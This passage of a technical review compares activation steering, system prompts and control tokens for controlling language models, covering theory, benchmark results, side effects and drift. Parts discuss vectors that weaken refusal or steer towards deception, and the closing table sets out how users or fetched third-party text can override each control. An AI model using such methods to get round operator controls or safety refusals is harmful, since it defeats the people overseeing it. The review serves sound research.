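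Most of the tests offered only two answers, and all used the same method of making vectors. A two-answer test can't detect some kinds of damage, because a model that puts more probability on the right "yes" or "no" counts as having adopted the character even if it can no longer write a sensible paragraph in that character.

A good fit also does not establish that steering changes a prior. The equation is a sum, and a constant added to it could equally represent a fixed amount of extra evidence. The effects of examples and steering could even add without sharing a direction. A model computes its scores for "yes" and "no" as weighted sums of the entries in its final residual stream, and the log-odds is the difference between those scores, so changes to different parts of the stream could still add.

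Bigelow and colleagues assume that examples and steering both move the activations towards the same concept vector, but their main tests measure only the model's answers. One exploratory experiment suggests that the relation may be less simple. When they computed steering vectors from questions preceded by examples, a single example was enough to change the direction abruptly. Rescaled to the length of the original vector, which was computed without examples, the new vectors steered the model less strongly than the original did.

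### Matching one attention head

Zhu and Zhu make the comparison inside the model. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), they ask when changing the activation of an existing token gives an attention head the same output as adding a prompt token. A head's output is a weighted average of values:

output = Σ_j a_j v_j / Σ_j a_j, with a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d_k)

The query *q* comes from the token that is reading the context, k_j and v_j are the key and value at position *j*, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. Suppose an operator adds a prompt token *p* after the last token *t* of the input. An experimenter can get the same output without *p* by changing the attention weight of *t* to a_t + a_p and its value to the average of v_t and v_p, weighted by a_t and a_p.

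For example, suppose token *t* has weight 1 and value 2, the prompt token *p* has weight 3 and value 6, and all the other tokens together have weight 4 and an average value of 1. With the prompt token, the head's output is (4×1 + 1×2 + 3×6) / 8 = 3. If steering instead gives *t* a weight of 4 and a value of 5, the output is (4×1 + 4×5) / 8, which is also 3.

Let W_K and W_V be the matrices that turn an activation *h* into a key and a value. A vector *r* added to the activation of *t* achieves the match if

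W_V r = [a_p / (a_t + a_p)] W_V (h_p − h_t)

q·W_K r = √d_k log[(a_t + a_p) / a_t]

The upper equation sets the value and the lower one sets the weight. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable *r* exists whenever some direction changes the attention score without changing the value. The experimenter can then choose an *r* that gives the right value and move it along that direction until the weight is also right. This condition is usually easy to meet in a single head, because a value has far fewer entries than the residual stream, so many directions leave it unchanged.

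However, the solution depends on the query, and each token of the answer has its own query. With *r* fixed, the match stays exact if the change in the query is at right angles to both the difference between the keys of *p* and *t* and the change that *r* makes to the key. If queries have 128 entries, the query can vary in at least 126 dimensions without affecting the match. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set where the match is exact, and it can't exceed the largest distance between any two of the original values.

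A longer prompt is harder to match with a vector. Each added token can introduce another key difference that the query must not disturb, so the query can vary in fewer directions. Adding the vector at more positions has the same effect, so steering more tokens doesn't necessarily make a vector a better substitute for a prompt.

The proof keeps all other activations fixed and leaves out positional information and the rescaling before each layer. It also covers only one head. A real layer has many heads that read the same residual stream, and each may need a different *r*. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which a vector can match either head separately, but no vector matches both. In another case, the errors of the two heads cancel when the layer combines their outputs, so a layer can match even if its heads don't. Matching one layer wouldn't ensure a match in the next, because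 the change also alters the queries and keys there.

One experiment tested whether the predicted geometry holds in a real model by fitting vectors to match prompts in OLMo 3 7B, using 100 examples and the model's full attention computation. The error was very small where the theory predicts a match and grew as the query moved away from that region. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

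They then compared an ordinary difference-in-means vector for safety with the vector that best reproduced the effect of a safety prompt across all the heads in a layer. The cosine similarity was positive in every layer they tested. They describe this as partial alignment, which is reasonable, but a comparison with an unrelated prompt would show how much of it is specific to safety. The matching vector isn't a practical replacement for a prompt, because computing it requires the activations that the prompt produces. An ordinary steering vector works on new inputs but isn't guaranteed to match any prompt exactly.

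### Steering only the first tokens

A system prompt occupies a few positions at the start of the context, while experimenters usually add a steering vector at every token of the answer. Zhu and Zhu asked whether a shorter intervention could be enough. Their method, prefix steering, starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a fixed number of tokens. With a length of one, it steers only that last prompt token.

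One plausible reason to stop steering after the prompt is that changing fewer tokens should do less damage to the model's knowledge and reasoning, according to the post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*. Steering only the prompt also adds no further computation as the answer grows. However, that post is about vectors trained for this purpose, whereas Zhu and Zhu used ordinary difference-in-means vectors.

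The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks were to respond safely to harmful requests, write with positive sentiment and be polite. For these, the measure of capability was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test. In the other two tasks, the model had to solve mathematics problems and put the final answer either in a box or in plain text, and the measure of capability was the share of correct answers. A judge model classified each response by whether it showed the target behaviour.

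To compare methods fairly, the researchers required the steered model to keep at least 80 per cent of its unsteered capability score. They used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control within that limit, then tested those settings on other examples.

Steering one or five tokens often retained much of the control of full steering and preserved more capability. In a closer study of safety in OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer increased control modestly but lowered MMLU-Pro scores further. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one but reduced capability somewhat, and full steering gave the strongest control in some settings. Gradually reducing the steering strength, or adjusting it at each token, didn't consistently work better than simply stopping.

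Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so an instruction to do so fits that tendency, while the plain-text instruction has to overcome it.

The advantage of a short prefix may be somewhat smaller than it appears. For ordinary vector addition, the search tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of an activation. If full steering was too weak at one of these and too damaging at the next, the best strength lay in between and the search missed it. But the results also held with COAST, which turns the activation towards the steering direction while keeping its length fixed.

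A shorter intervention can make up for some of its brevity by being stronger. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector with strength λ at several positions. To have the same effect on a head by steering only position *j*, the strength should be about

β = λ × (total attention on the steered positions) / (attention on position *j*)

If two positions receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first requires four times the strength to match the effect of steering both. The formula would be exact if steering left the attention weights unchanged. When Zhu and Zhu compared steering one position with steering 128 in OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of the strengths tested. They did not use the formula to choose the strength for the behavioural tests, because imitating full steering exactly might also reproduce the damage it causes.

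It's less clear why the effect persists after steering stops. Zhu and Zhu consider whether steering causes a lasting change in the model's internal state or whether the generated text carries the effect. The text is an obvious explanation for refusal. In one example, the steered model began with "Sorry", and a model that has written "Sorry" is likely to continue refusing. The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way, because the model first works through the problem and uses the required format only at the end.

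The key–value cache could preserve the change, because it keeps the last prompt token's altered keys and values for the rest of the answer. Later tokens can attend to them as they would to a control token at the end of the prompt. To test whether the effect comes from the cache or from the generated text, an experimenter could let the steered model write its reasoning, recompute the cache without steering and then ask for the final line. If the format still appeared, the text would be enough to produce it. Yang and colleagues' work on refusal suggests that both the cache and the text may contribute, since text from a steered run had part of the vector's effect by itself.

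### Why no prompt matches a steered state

Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state. They require the states themselves to match, which is a stricter standard than matching behaviour or the output of one head. The fact that prompts are countable is not enough to prove their result, because a steered state is a single point that could coincide with some prompt's state.

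They instead treat the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖h_prompt(Θ) − h_steered(Θ)‖²

The states match exactly when *g* is zero. If the model is built from analytic functions, which equal a power series around every point, then *g* is analytic too. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero. For instance, x² − 9 is zero only at 3 and −3, so a number drawn at random between −10 and 10 is almost surely neither. For each pair of prompts, it is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that makes the states differ. Randomly drawn weights will then almost surely make them differ for that pair and, because there are only countably many pairs, for all pairs at once.

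Trained weights are not random draws, so the argument relies on Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that a finite number of training steps from a random start does not make the states of different prompts collide. The argument also assumes that the model's MLPs use a smooth activation function such as GELU, rather than one with a sharp corner, and that steering adds the same vector at every position.

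For difference-in-means vectors, Mishra and colleagues assume that each set has at least two prompts, that the prompts vary somewhat in length, and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. They consider these conditions true of any practical set of examples. Read literally, the condition on tokens fails for chat models, because formatted prompts all begin with the same special token and usually end with the same ones. This is probably a flaw in the wording rather than the result, because when both sets end with the same token, its embedding cancels out of the difference and that part of the proof still holds.

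The theorem has two more important limits. Computers store activations with finite precision, so exact matches are possible in principle, and Mishra and colleagues leave this case to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover prompts made of learned vectors, which need not correspond to any token. Training can adjust these vectors to target a particular state, which is impossible with a fixed vocabulary. In a preliminary test, though, prefixes of up to 15 learned vectors did not reproduce the steered answers.

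### Searching for a matching prompt

No experiment can try every prompt, so Mishra and colleagues ran two more limited searches on three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and about 1 billion parameters. They combined ten harmful requests with a vector that weakens refusal, and ten questions with a persona vector for "evil".

The inversion test uses SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that produces the recorded activation, and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but it failed at the first token for every prompt and model when the activations were steered.

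This failure was almost inevitable because the model has read only one token at the first position, so prompts can produce at most one activation there for each token in the vocabulary. Almost any vector large enough to steer the model will move the activation away from all of these. SipIt also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, so it can't find a longer instruction that would have a similar effect.

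When Mishra and colleagues chose the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they mostly recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. Given this reconstructed prompt, the model behaved as it does without steering. They conclude that steering causes unnatural shifts that other prompts cannot reproduce. A simpler explanation for the reconstruction is that an activation may depend much more on the token the model has just read than on the added vector. The closest token would then identify the word at that position but reveal little about the behaviour steering produces.

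In the many-example test, which allows longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put between 1 and 64 harmful requests, each with an answer written by the steered model, before a new request. They then compared the unsteered model's activations after these examples with the activations under steering, at the same tokens of the request and answer. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other models, the distance stayed flat or rose slightly.

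They take this as evidence that examples and steering weaken refusal by different mechanisms. They may be right, but total distance is a poor test. Suppose the ordinary activation is (0, 0) and steering moves it to (2, 0). If the examples move it to (2, 5), they move it as far along the first coordinate as steering does, yet its distance from the steered state rises from 2 to 5. The second coordinate represents everything else that 64 requests and answers change, such as topic and style. A better test would measure how far the examples move the activation along the steering vector, and compare that with how far harmless examples of the same length move it.

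Another of their experiments shows more clearly that a model can write the same text from different internal states. They gave Llama-3.2-1B an answer it had written under steering and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those tokens did not match the steered ones. They note that this is not a useful way to get new information out of a model, because the prompt already contains the answer.

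### How far apart the states are

The theorem rules out an exact match but not a very close one. A limited context window allows only finitely many prompts, so some prompt must come closest to a given steered state. The theorem shows that the distance between that prompt's state and the steered one is almost surely greater than zero, but it doesn't estimate how large the distance is. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered states are to natural ones for future work.

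Closeness matters because similar states tend to lead to similar outputs. If *f* is the function that turns an activation into scores for the next token, and *e* is the difference between two states, then for small differences

‖f(h + e) − f(h)‖ ≤ L‖e‖

where *L* measures how sensitive the later layers are. When the right side is small enough, both states give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. A small difference can still grow over a long answer, since one different word changes the context for everything after it.

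Two distant states may also behave alike, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about steering vectors implies. The distance between two states is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A natural comparison is the distance between the states that two wordings of the same instruction produce. By that standard, a steering method such as Heyman and Vandeputte's, which distils a prompt's effect into a simpler intervention, could be a close substitute for the prompt without matching it exactly.

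### Which kinds of sharing the results support

Mishra and colleagues present their theorem partly as a reply to the belief model. They accept the model as a useful abstraction but argue that steering and examples are not equivalent inside the network. They are right if "equivalent" means producing the same complete activations. But Bigelow and colleagues' equation describes the probability of an answer, and a prompt with 36 examples can give the same probability as a steered prompt with 16 even if every activation differs. An operator can therefore use steering to make up for a shortage of examples, or examples to make up for weak steering, on yes-or-no questions and within the tested range of steering strengths.

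It is not known whether examples in the prompt and the steering vector act along the same direction. The belief model assumes that they do, and the many-example test seems to be evidence against this, but neither measures how far activations move along the steering vector. If examples work through that direction, the projection of the activations onto it should grow with N^(1−α), as the log-odds do, and removing that component should weaken the examples' effect. If the log-odds rose while the projection stayed the same, the two signals would probably be combining only near the output.

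Zhu and Zhu show that a steered token can have the same effect on an attention head as a prompt token, but their method depends on raising the attention that one token receives. Steering usually adds a vector at every position instead. The calculation for refusal vectors showed that this leaves the attention weights almost unchanged and contributes the same amount to a head's output whatever the query is. A prompt token contributes more when a later token's query matches its key, and so does a vector added at a single position. Prefix steering therefore resembles a prompt more closely than full steering does.

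## Strength of control and side effects

An operator choosing between control tokens, prompts and steering vectors needs to know how strongly each produces the target behaviour and how it affects the rest of the answer. Nearly all the evidence compares prompts with vectors, and few experiments include control tokens.

### How researchers score control

Researchers usually measure some combination of whether the target behaviour is present, whether the text is fluent, whether it still addresses the request, and whether the model keeps unrelated capabilities. A judge can assess the first three from the steered answer, but unrelated capabilities need separate tests, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

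Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, combine the first three measures into one number. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of a concept (*c*), for its relation to the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f) = 3cif / (if + cf + ci)

The second form shows why one zero cancels success elsewhere: it makes the whole numerator zero. Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge and asks it how to cook rice. These invented answers show the difference from an ordinary average:

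| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good recipe with no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Fluent praise of the bridge with no rice | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A recipe with one forced mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| A recipe set in a kitchen overlooking the bridge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With an ordinary average, a model that ignored the control would score two thirds of the maximum. The harmonic mean prevents this, but averaging harmonic means across answers does not show why a method failed. A method would average 0.24 if 12 per cent of its answers were perfect and the rest scored zero, whether the zeros came from steering too weakly or too strongly.

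The scores also depend on the judge. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), 23 people rated 296 answers on the same three scales. They and the judge model ranked four steering methods and the unsteered model in the same order. On individual answers, their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.55 for concept and for instruction, but only at 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77 per cent of answers the top fluency score, and the judge was stricter. The judge's rankings of methods are therefore more trustworthy than small differences in its fluency scores.

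### AxBench and the results that followed

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, so many are narrow topics or kinds of word. For each concept, the model answered ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. The researchers used five of these instructions to choose the strength and the other five to test it. For the prompting condition, another model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the everyday instruction.

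Prompting averaged 0.894 across the two models, compared with 0.615 for fine-tuning with LoRA, 0.239 for difference in means and 0.165 for sparse autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, produced the best vectors, which averaged 0.543. It trains one direction both to detect a concept and to make answers containing it more probable.

Heyman and Vandeputte later compared their methods with published results on one layer of each model:

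| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Constant vector trained on example answers, one layer | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Constant vector trained to match prompted activations, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR trained to match prompted activations, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

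HyperSteer uses a second network to produce an intervention from the request and a description of the desired change. It performed about as well as prompting, and the all-layer replacement models (PSR) performed better.

The rows for the two constant vectors are the most informative, because these vectors are added to the model in the same way as a difference in means. In the larger model, the better one scored almost three times as high as the difference in means, so much of the original gap came from the choice of vector rather than a limit of adding vectors. However, the objective that worked best in the larger model did worse in the smaller one, so there is no reliable method yet for finding a good vector.

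The examples in *AxBench* may have put difference in means at a disadvantage. A stronger model wrote the answers that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote those that didn't. Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's would also capture the difference between the two models' styles. The activations also came from finished answers, whereas Ye and colleagues found that activations from just before an answer usually make better vectors.

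The same directions were very good at detecting concepts. Given one passage with a concept and one without, difference in means would rank them correctly about 94 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a prompted judge. A direction that detects something well may still control it poorly, as with the trigger features in Gaperon.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders were also too low. When they used labelled examples to select and describe the autoencoders' features, steering with those features scored almost as well as LoRA. This was a large improvement, but still worse than prompting.

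Xenos and colleagues kept the simple recipe and tried to clean the vector. They start from the difference between the target concept's mean activation μ_t and the average μ_G of all the concepts' means, then project it onto a small subspace:

v = P(μ_t − μ_G)

To find the subspace, they compute how widely each concept's examples spread around μ_G in every direction. They keep the directions where the target concept's spread most exceeds the average spread of the other concepts. This should remove variation that all the concepts share, such as topic or writing style.

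On 50 concepts from *AxBench*, the filtered vectors scored 0.84 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.48 for difference in means and 1.03 for prompting. Prompting also scored highest in the other two models. On separate benchmarks for truthfulness, personality and emotion, the filtered vectors beat prompting in all three models. In Gemma, for example, they scored 89 out of 100 for emotion, compared with 77 for prompting. However, Xenos and colleagues picked the best-scoring strength for each vector on the test prompts and used only a short, untuned instruction for prompting. A better-written prompt might have narrowed or reversed these differences.

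By 2026, the best steering methods matched or beat prompts on this benchmark, while the simplest did much worse than prompts. All these models have nine billion parameters or fewer. Prompting improved much more than ReFT-r1 did between the two Gemma sizes, so the results could differ in much larger models.

### Personality traits and public figures

An average over hundreds of concepts says little about which kinds of behaviour suit a vector. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They made the vectors from opposed prompts, in the same way as persona vectors, and added them at layer 15. The competing prompt told the model "You are", followed by a description. A judge model scored how clearly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

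| Kind of behaviour | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results were mixed for the remaining group, style and format. A vector could produce double spacing, but often did worse than the baseline at getting the model to use capital letters.

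Bas and Novak conclude that vectors can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that an impersonation needs. Their results are consistent with this, but their experiment can't show that missing knowledge is the cause. A prompt that names Marie Curie gives every layer tokens from which to retrieve facts about her, whereas a vector added at layer 15 takes effect only after the earlier layers have processed an ordinary question. Averaging over many answers may also preserve her manner of speaking but lose the individual facts. Testing other layers would help distinguish these explanations.

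The leads of two or three points are too small to establish that vectors are better for traits. Bas and Novak also identify the prompted model as Llama 3.1 8B in their methods but as Llama-2-70B in a caption. The gap of almost 38 points for public figures is much harder to dismiss.

Steering made answers much less relevant and coherent in these experiments. Mean relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. As Bas and Novak raised the steering strength from 1 to 20, the target behaviour first became clearer and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. If the averages include the strongest settings, the damage at a well-chosen strength is smaller than these figures suggest.

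This damage also makes the hallucination result, where the vector scored more than 60 points above prompting, harder to interpret. The vector may represent a tendency to make things up, but a model steered too strongly will also make false statements because its text becomes incoherent.

Bas and Novak found no relation between success and the size of the difference between the two groups of examples (correlation −0.05). Braun's index, which did predict success, also accounts for the spread within each group, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

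### Behaviours that change together

Steering can change other behaviours even when the text stays fluent and relevant. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), who also wrote *COSMIC*, built the *SteeringControl* benchmark to look for such changes. They steered Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards one of three targets: answering harmful requests, showing less bias, or hallucinating less. They then tested the steered model on the other targets and on further behaviours such as sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and expert-level reasoning.

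They measure effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the targets:

effectiveness = (steered score − usual score) / (1 − usual score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.25. Their other measure, entanglement, is the size of the shift in behaviours they did not try to steer.

Directional ablation along a difference in means was the most effective of five methods, but also the most entangled. One variant removes the component along the direction, then adds back the average component from examples without the behaviour. This variant caused less entanglement but was less effective. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it would move the first coordinate to 1, whereas ordinary ablation moves it to 0. We would expect the lower entanglement if ordinary ablation often pushes activations past their normal range.

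Sycophancy and anthropomorphism (a model's tendency to describe itself in human terms) changed more than scores on reasoning and common misconceptions. Studies that check for side effects only with a reasoning or factual test could therefore miss the larger ones. The tests of social behaviours used only 110 prompts each, so a rate near 50 per cent has a sampling error of about five points, and some of the smaller shifts may be noise.

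Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. This produced most of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and entanglement. It works partly by not steering the model on unrelated questions, so it may do little to reduce side effects on questions where steering is active. They did not run the benchmark with system prompts. An instruction to avoid stereotypes might also change how much a model flatters its users, and we can't tell from these results whether that change would be smaller than with a vector.

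Some unwanted changes come directly from the examples used to build a vector. To demonstrate this, Xenos and colleagues took about 90 per cent of the examples for ten concepts from a single cluster of topics. The unfiltered vectors then pointed mostly towards that topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and their score fell by 46 per cent. The filtered vectors had a similarity of 0.07, and their score fell by 12 per cent. Better examples or filtering can prevent this kind of side effect. Entanglement caused by overlapping directions in the model itself would be harder to remove.

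### What strong steering does to a text

Summaries are useful for studying side effects because the source text shows what the model should have written. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each from 100 pairs of texts.

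Quality deteriorated in two stages as steering strength increased. First, the models invented facts that fit the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article when they were steered toward positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Models invented more facts with sentiment vectors than with readability vectors, perhaps because simplifying sentences doesn't require changing the facts. Quality dropped substantially in all models at strengths above 2, though less in larger models.

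Toxicity was the hardest property to produce. The toxicity vector had little effect below a strength of about 2, and at that strength the summaries often consisted of repeated insults. The models probably resisted coherent toxic writing because of their safety training. The toxicity vector also made sentiment more negative, but the sentiment vectors hardly affected toxicity. Otherwise, the vectors generally didn't affect the other measured properties. These results look more encouraging than those in *SteeringControl*, but the summaries were tested for only a few properties, none of them a social behaviour like sycophancy.

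A steered model can lose some of its capabilities and still write readable text. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct towards honesty or compassion, using settings that kept at least 90 per cent of its normal coherence. Adding the same vector at every token still lowered its results on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers.

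Their best alternative changes only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. If ρ is an activation's position along the steering direction v̂, and *m* is the boundary between examples with and without the trait, the rule is

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

With α = 1 and a boundary at 3, a token at 1 moves to 5, one at 2.9 moves only to 3.1, and one at 4 doesn't move. This selective steering preserved capabilities better than constant steering. A second rule, which moves every token below the boundary to the same target, was nearly as good, except for honesty in Llama. In that case, the activations for ordinary test questions lay near or below the boundary, so the method steered many tokens that had nothing to do with honesty. How well selective steering works therefore depends on where neutral text falls relative to the boundary, which can't be determined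 from examples of honest and dishonest answers alone.

Braun and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they switched steering off for tokens already far enough along the vector. Text quality fell less, but control became weaker. Prefix steering also limits damage, by steering only the first few tokens.

### Side effects of system prompts

Prompts can also have side effects, although researchers often treat the prompted answer as the undamaged baseline. Some of the clearest evidence comes from prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested 12 persona prompts on six models. Every version of the expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, and the shortest version lowered it least. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores answers out of ten, expert personas lowered scores by 0.65 points for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and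 0.10 for mathematics. One suggested explanation is that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

One of the same personas, which told the model to act as a safety monitor, made it refuse more attacks on every safety benchmark. A prompt, like a vector, can therefore improve the behaviour it targets while harming an unrelated capability.

*Principled Personas* (2025) reports more favourable results for expert personas, which usually helped or made no difference. But adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the average effect of an expert persona remains unclear. Both show that it's worth testing a system prompt on questions unrelated to its purpose.

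Formatting instructions may also make answers less coherent. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, coherence fell in all four models when the prompt included the instruction. The drop was smallest in Gemma-2-9B (96.6 to 94.8) and largest in Mistral-7B (90.5 to 81.5). Part of the drop may come from the judge giving unusual formats lower scores, since text written entirely in lower case can look careless even when it makes sense.

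An instruction can make the target behaviour worse. Xenos and colleagues scored truthfulness as the percentage of true answers times the percentage of informative answers, divided by 100. Their prompt raised this score from 51.8 to 58.7 in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 79.5 to 71.9 in Gemma-2-9B.

These losses are smaller than the damage from strong steering, and Braun and colleagues found that prompts had almost no effect on the quality of summaries. But the persona studies tested knowledge and the summarisation study tested writing, so they don't compare the two methods on the same scale. They also don't show whether a long system prompt with many instructions reduces accuracy more than a short persona does.

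### Drift over a conversation

System prompts and vectors tend to fail in different ways as a conversation gets longer. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B for each method. The model had to keep bringing in a concept, such as islands or mathematical operations, while answering a fixed series of follow-up questions. The table shows the percentage of replies that met each criterion, averaged separately over the first three and last three turns.

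| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Difference in means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Filtered vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

The prompted model's replies remained well written but increasingly left out the concept. One likely reason is that the model's attention is divided between the instruction and a growing amount of other text. Twenty replies of up to 300 tokens can add 6,000 tokens to the context.

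A steering vector doesn't fade in this way, because the software adds it again at every new token. But its effects can accumulate, since the model's steered replies become part of its input and their altered keys and values stay in the cache. With the ordinary vector, the replies ended in repetition loops, even though the concept appeared about as often as before.

The filtered vector scored nine points higher than the system prompt on the combined measure. With only 30 conversations, that difference could easily be due to chance. The judge also stopped scoring relevance after the first turn, because later questions depended on earlier ones. After that, a model that wrote fluently about islands would have counted as a success whatever the user asked.

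Repetition also increased with uniform steering in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Herbster and colleagues ran conversations of five turns for honesty and ten for compassion, with a second copy of the model playing the user. All their methods maintained the target trait. Constant steering produced the most repetitive text, which also became less coherent under compassion steering. The rule that acts only on tokens below the boundary produced the least repetition, close to the normal level in the honesty conversations. So steering every turn does not always cause the collapse that Xenos and colleagues observed, but testing a vector on single questions won't reveal the collapse when it does occur.

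### Using a prompt and a vector together

An operator with access to the model's internals can combine the methods. In the summarisation study, a prompt and a moderate vector together controlled the text more strongly than either did alone. With an encouraging prompt and a vector at strength 0.5, Gemma 3 12B reached an average sentiment of about 0.5, on a scale where zero is neutral. Without the encouraging prompt, reaching the same sentiment required a vector strength of about 1.5. Adding the prompt therefore allows the operator to use a weaker vector, which does less damage.

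At the same steering strength, however, combining the methods could reduce quality more than steering alone did. The combination helps only if the operator also lowers the steering strength. Braun and colleagues found the best balance at moderate strengths, and very strong vectors still ruined the summaries.

How much a vector adds also depends on the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, an encouraging prompt raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, and a vector at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. In larger models, prompts and vectors were about equally effective, because prompting improved more with model size. This agrees with the pattern in *AxBench*.

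Heyman and Vandeputte obtained a similar result for formatting. When they added a single-layer PSR model, trained on example answers, to the written instruction, compliance rose from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by six points in Mistral-7B but hardly changed in Gemma-2-9B, so whether the combination is worthwhile may depend on the model as much as on the task.

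### The three methods side by side

None of these benchmarks includes control tokens. The closest comparison comes from Radevski and colleagues, who tested tokens, instructions and vectors on languages and formats. Castillo and colleagues also compared all three methods, but their control tokens were in a different model from the prompts and vectors. The percentages for combined controls below are Radevski and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B with two or three behaviours. The figures for inference overhead are estimates from *On representation steering* for a context of 4,096 tokens. They exclude the work of setting up a vector, which can be considerable. *AxBench* tried 14 strengths for every concept, whereas each prompt needed one run.

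| | Control token | System prompt | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of control | About equal to instructions for single formats and languages; **no direct comparison** for character traits | Ahead of simple vectors on *AxBench* and for public figures | About equal to prompts for personality traits; the best trained methods match or beat prompts on *AxBench* |
| Side effects | Conditional training can weaken coding; **no direct comparison** with the other methods | Usually fluent, but personas can reduce accuracy; **no direct comparison** with vectors on entanglement | Irrelevance, invented facts and repetition at high strength; can also change behaviours such as sycophancy |
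| Adjustability | Separate tokens for different levels, or a threshold on a token's probability; **no direct comparison** | Rewording, with effects that are hard to predict | A continuous strength, but with a limited useful range |
| Several controls at once | 76.9% for two and 59.5% for three, with a trained composition token | 71.8% for two and 54.0% for three | 0.5% for two and 0.1% for three, with one type of vector |
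| Running cost | One cache entry for each token; **no direct comparison** | About 2.5% more cache for a 100-token prompt | About 0.02% more memory, plus a small calculation at each steered token |

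## How easily each kind of control is overridden

Most of the comparisons so far involved nobody who wanted the control to fail. In practice, a user may want an answer that the operator has ruled out, and a web page that the model reads may contain instructions of its own. What such a person can do depends on their access:

| Who opposes the control | System prompt | Control token | Activation steering |
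|---|---|---|---|
| A user who can only send text | Can write opposing instructions | Can imitate the token, or insert it if the software lets it through | Can't remove the vector, but can write text that works against it |
| A third party whose text a tool fetches | The same, from a source that should rank lower | The same | The same |
| Someone who runs the model themselves | Can delete it | Can insert, omit or retrain it | Can remove or reverse it |

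The three methods therefore differ mainly in how well they hold up against text.

### Instructions and objections in one channel

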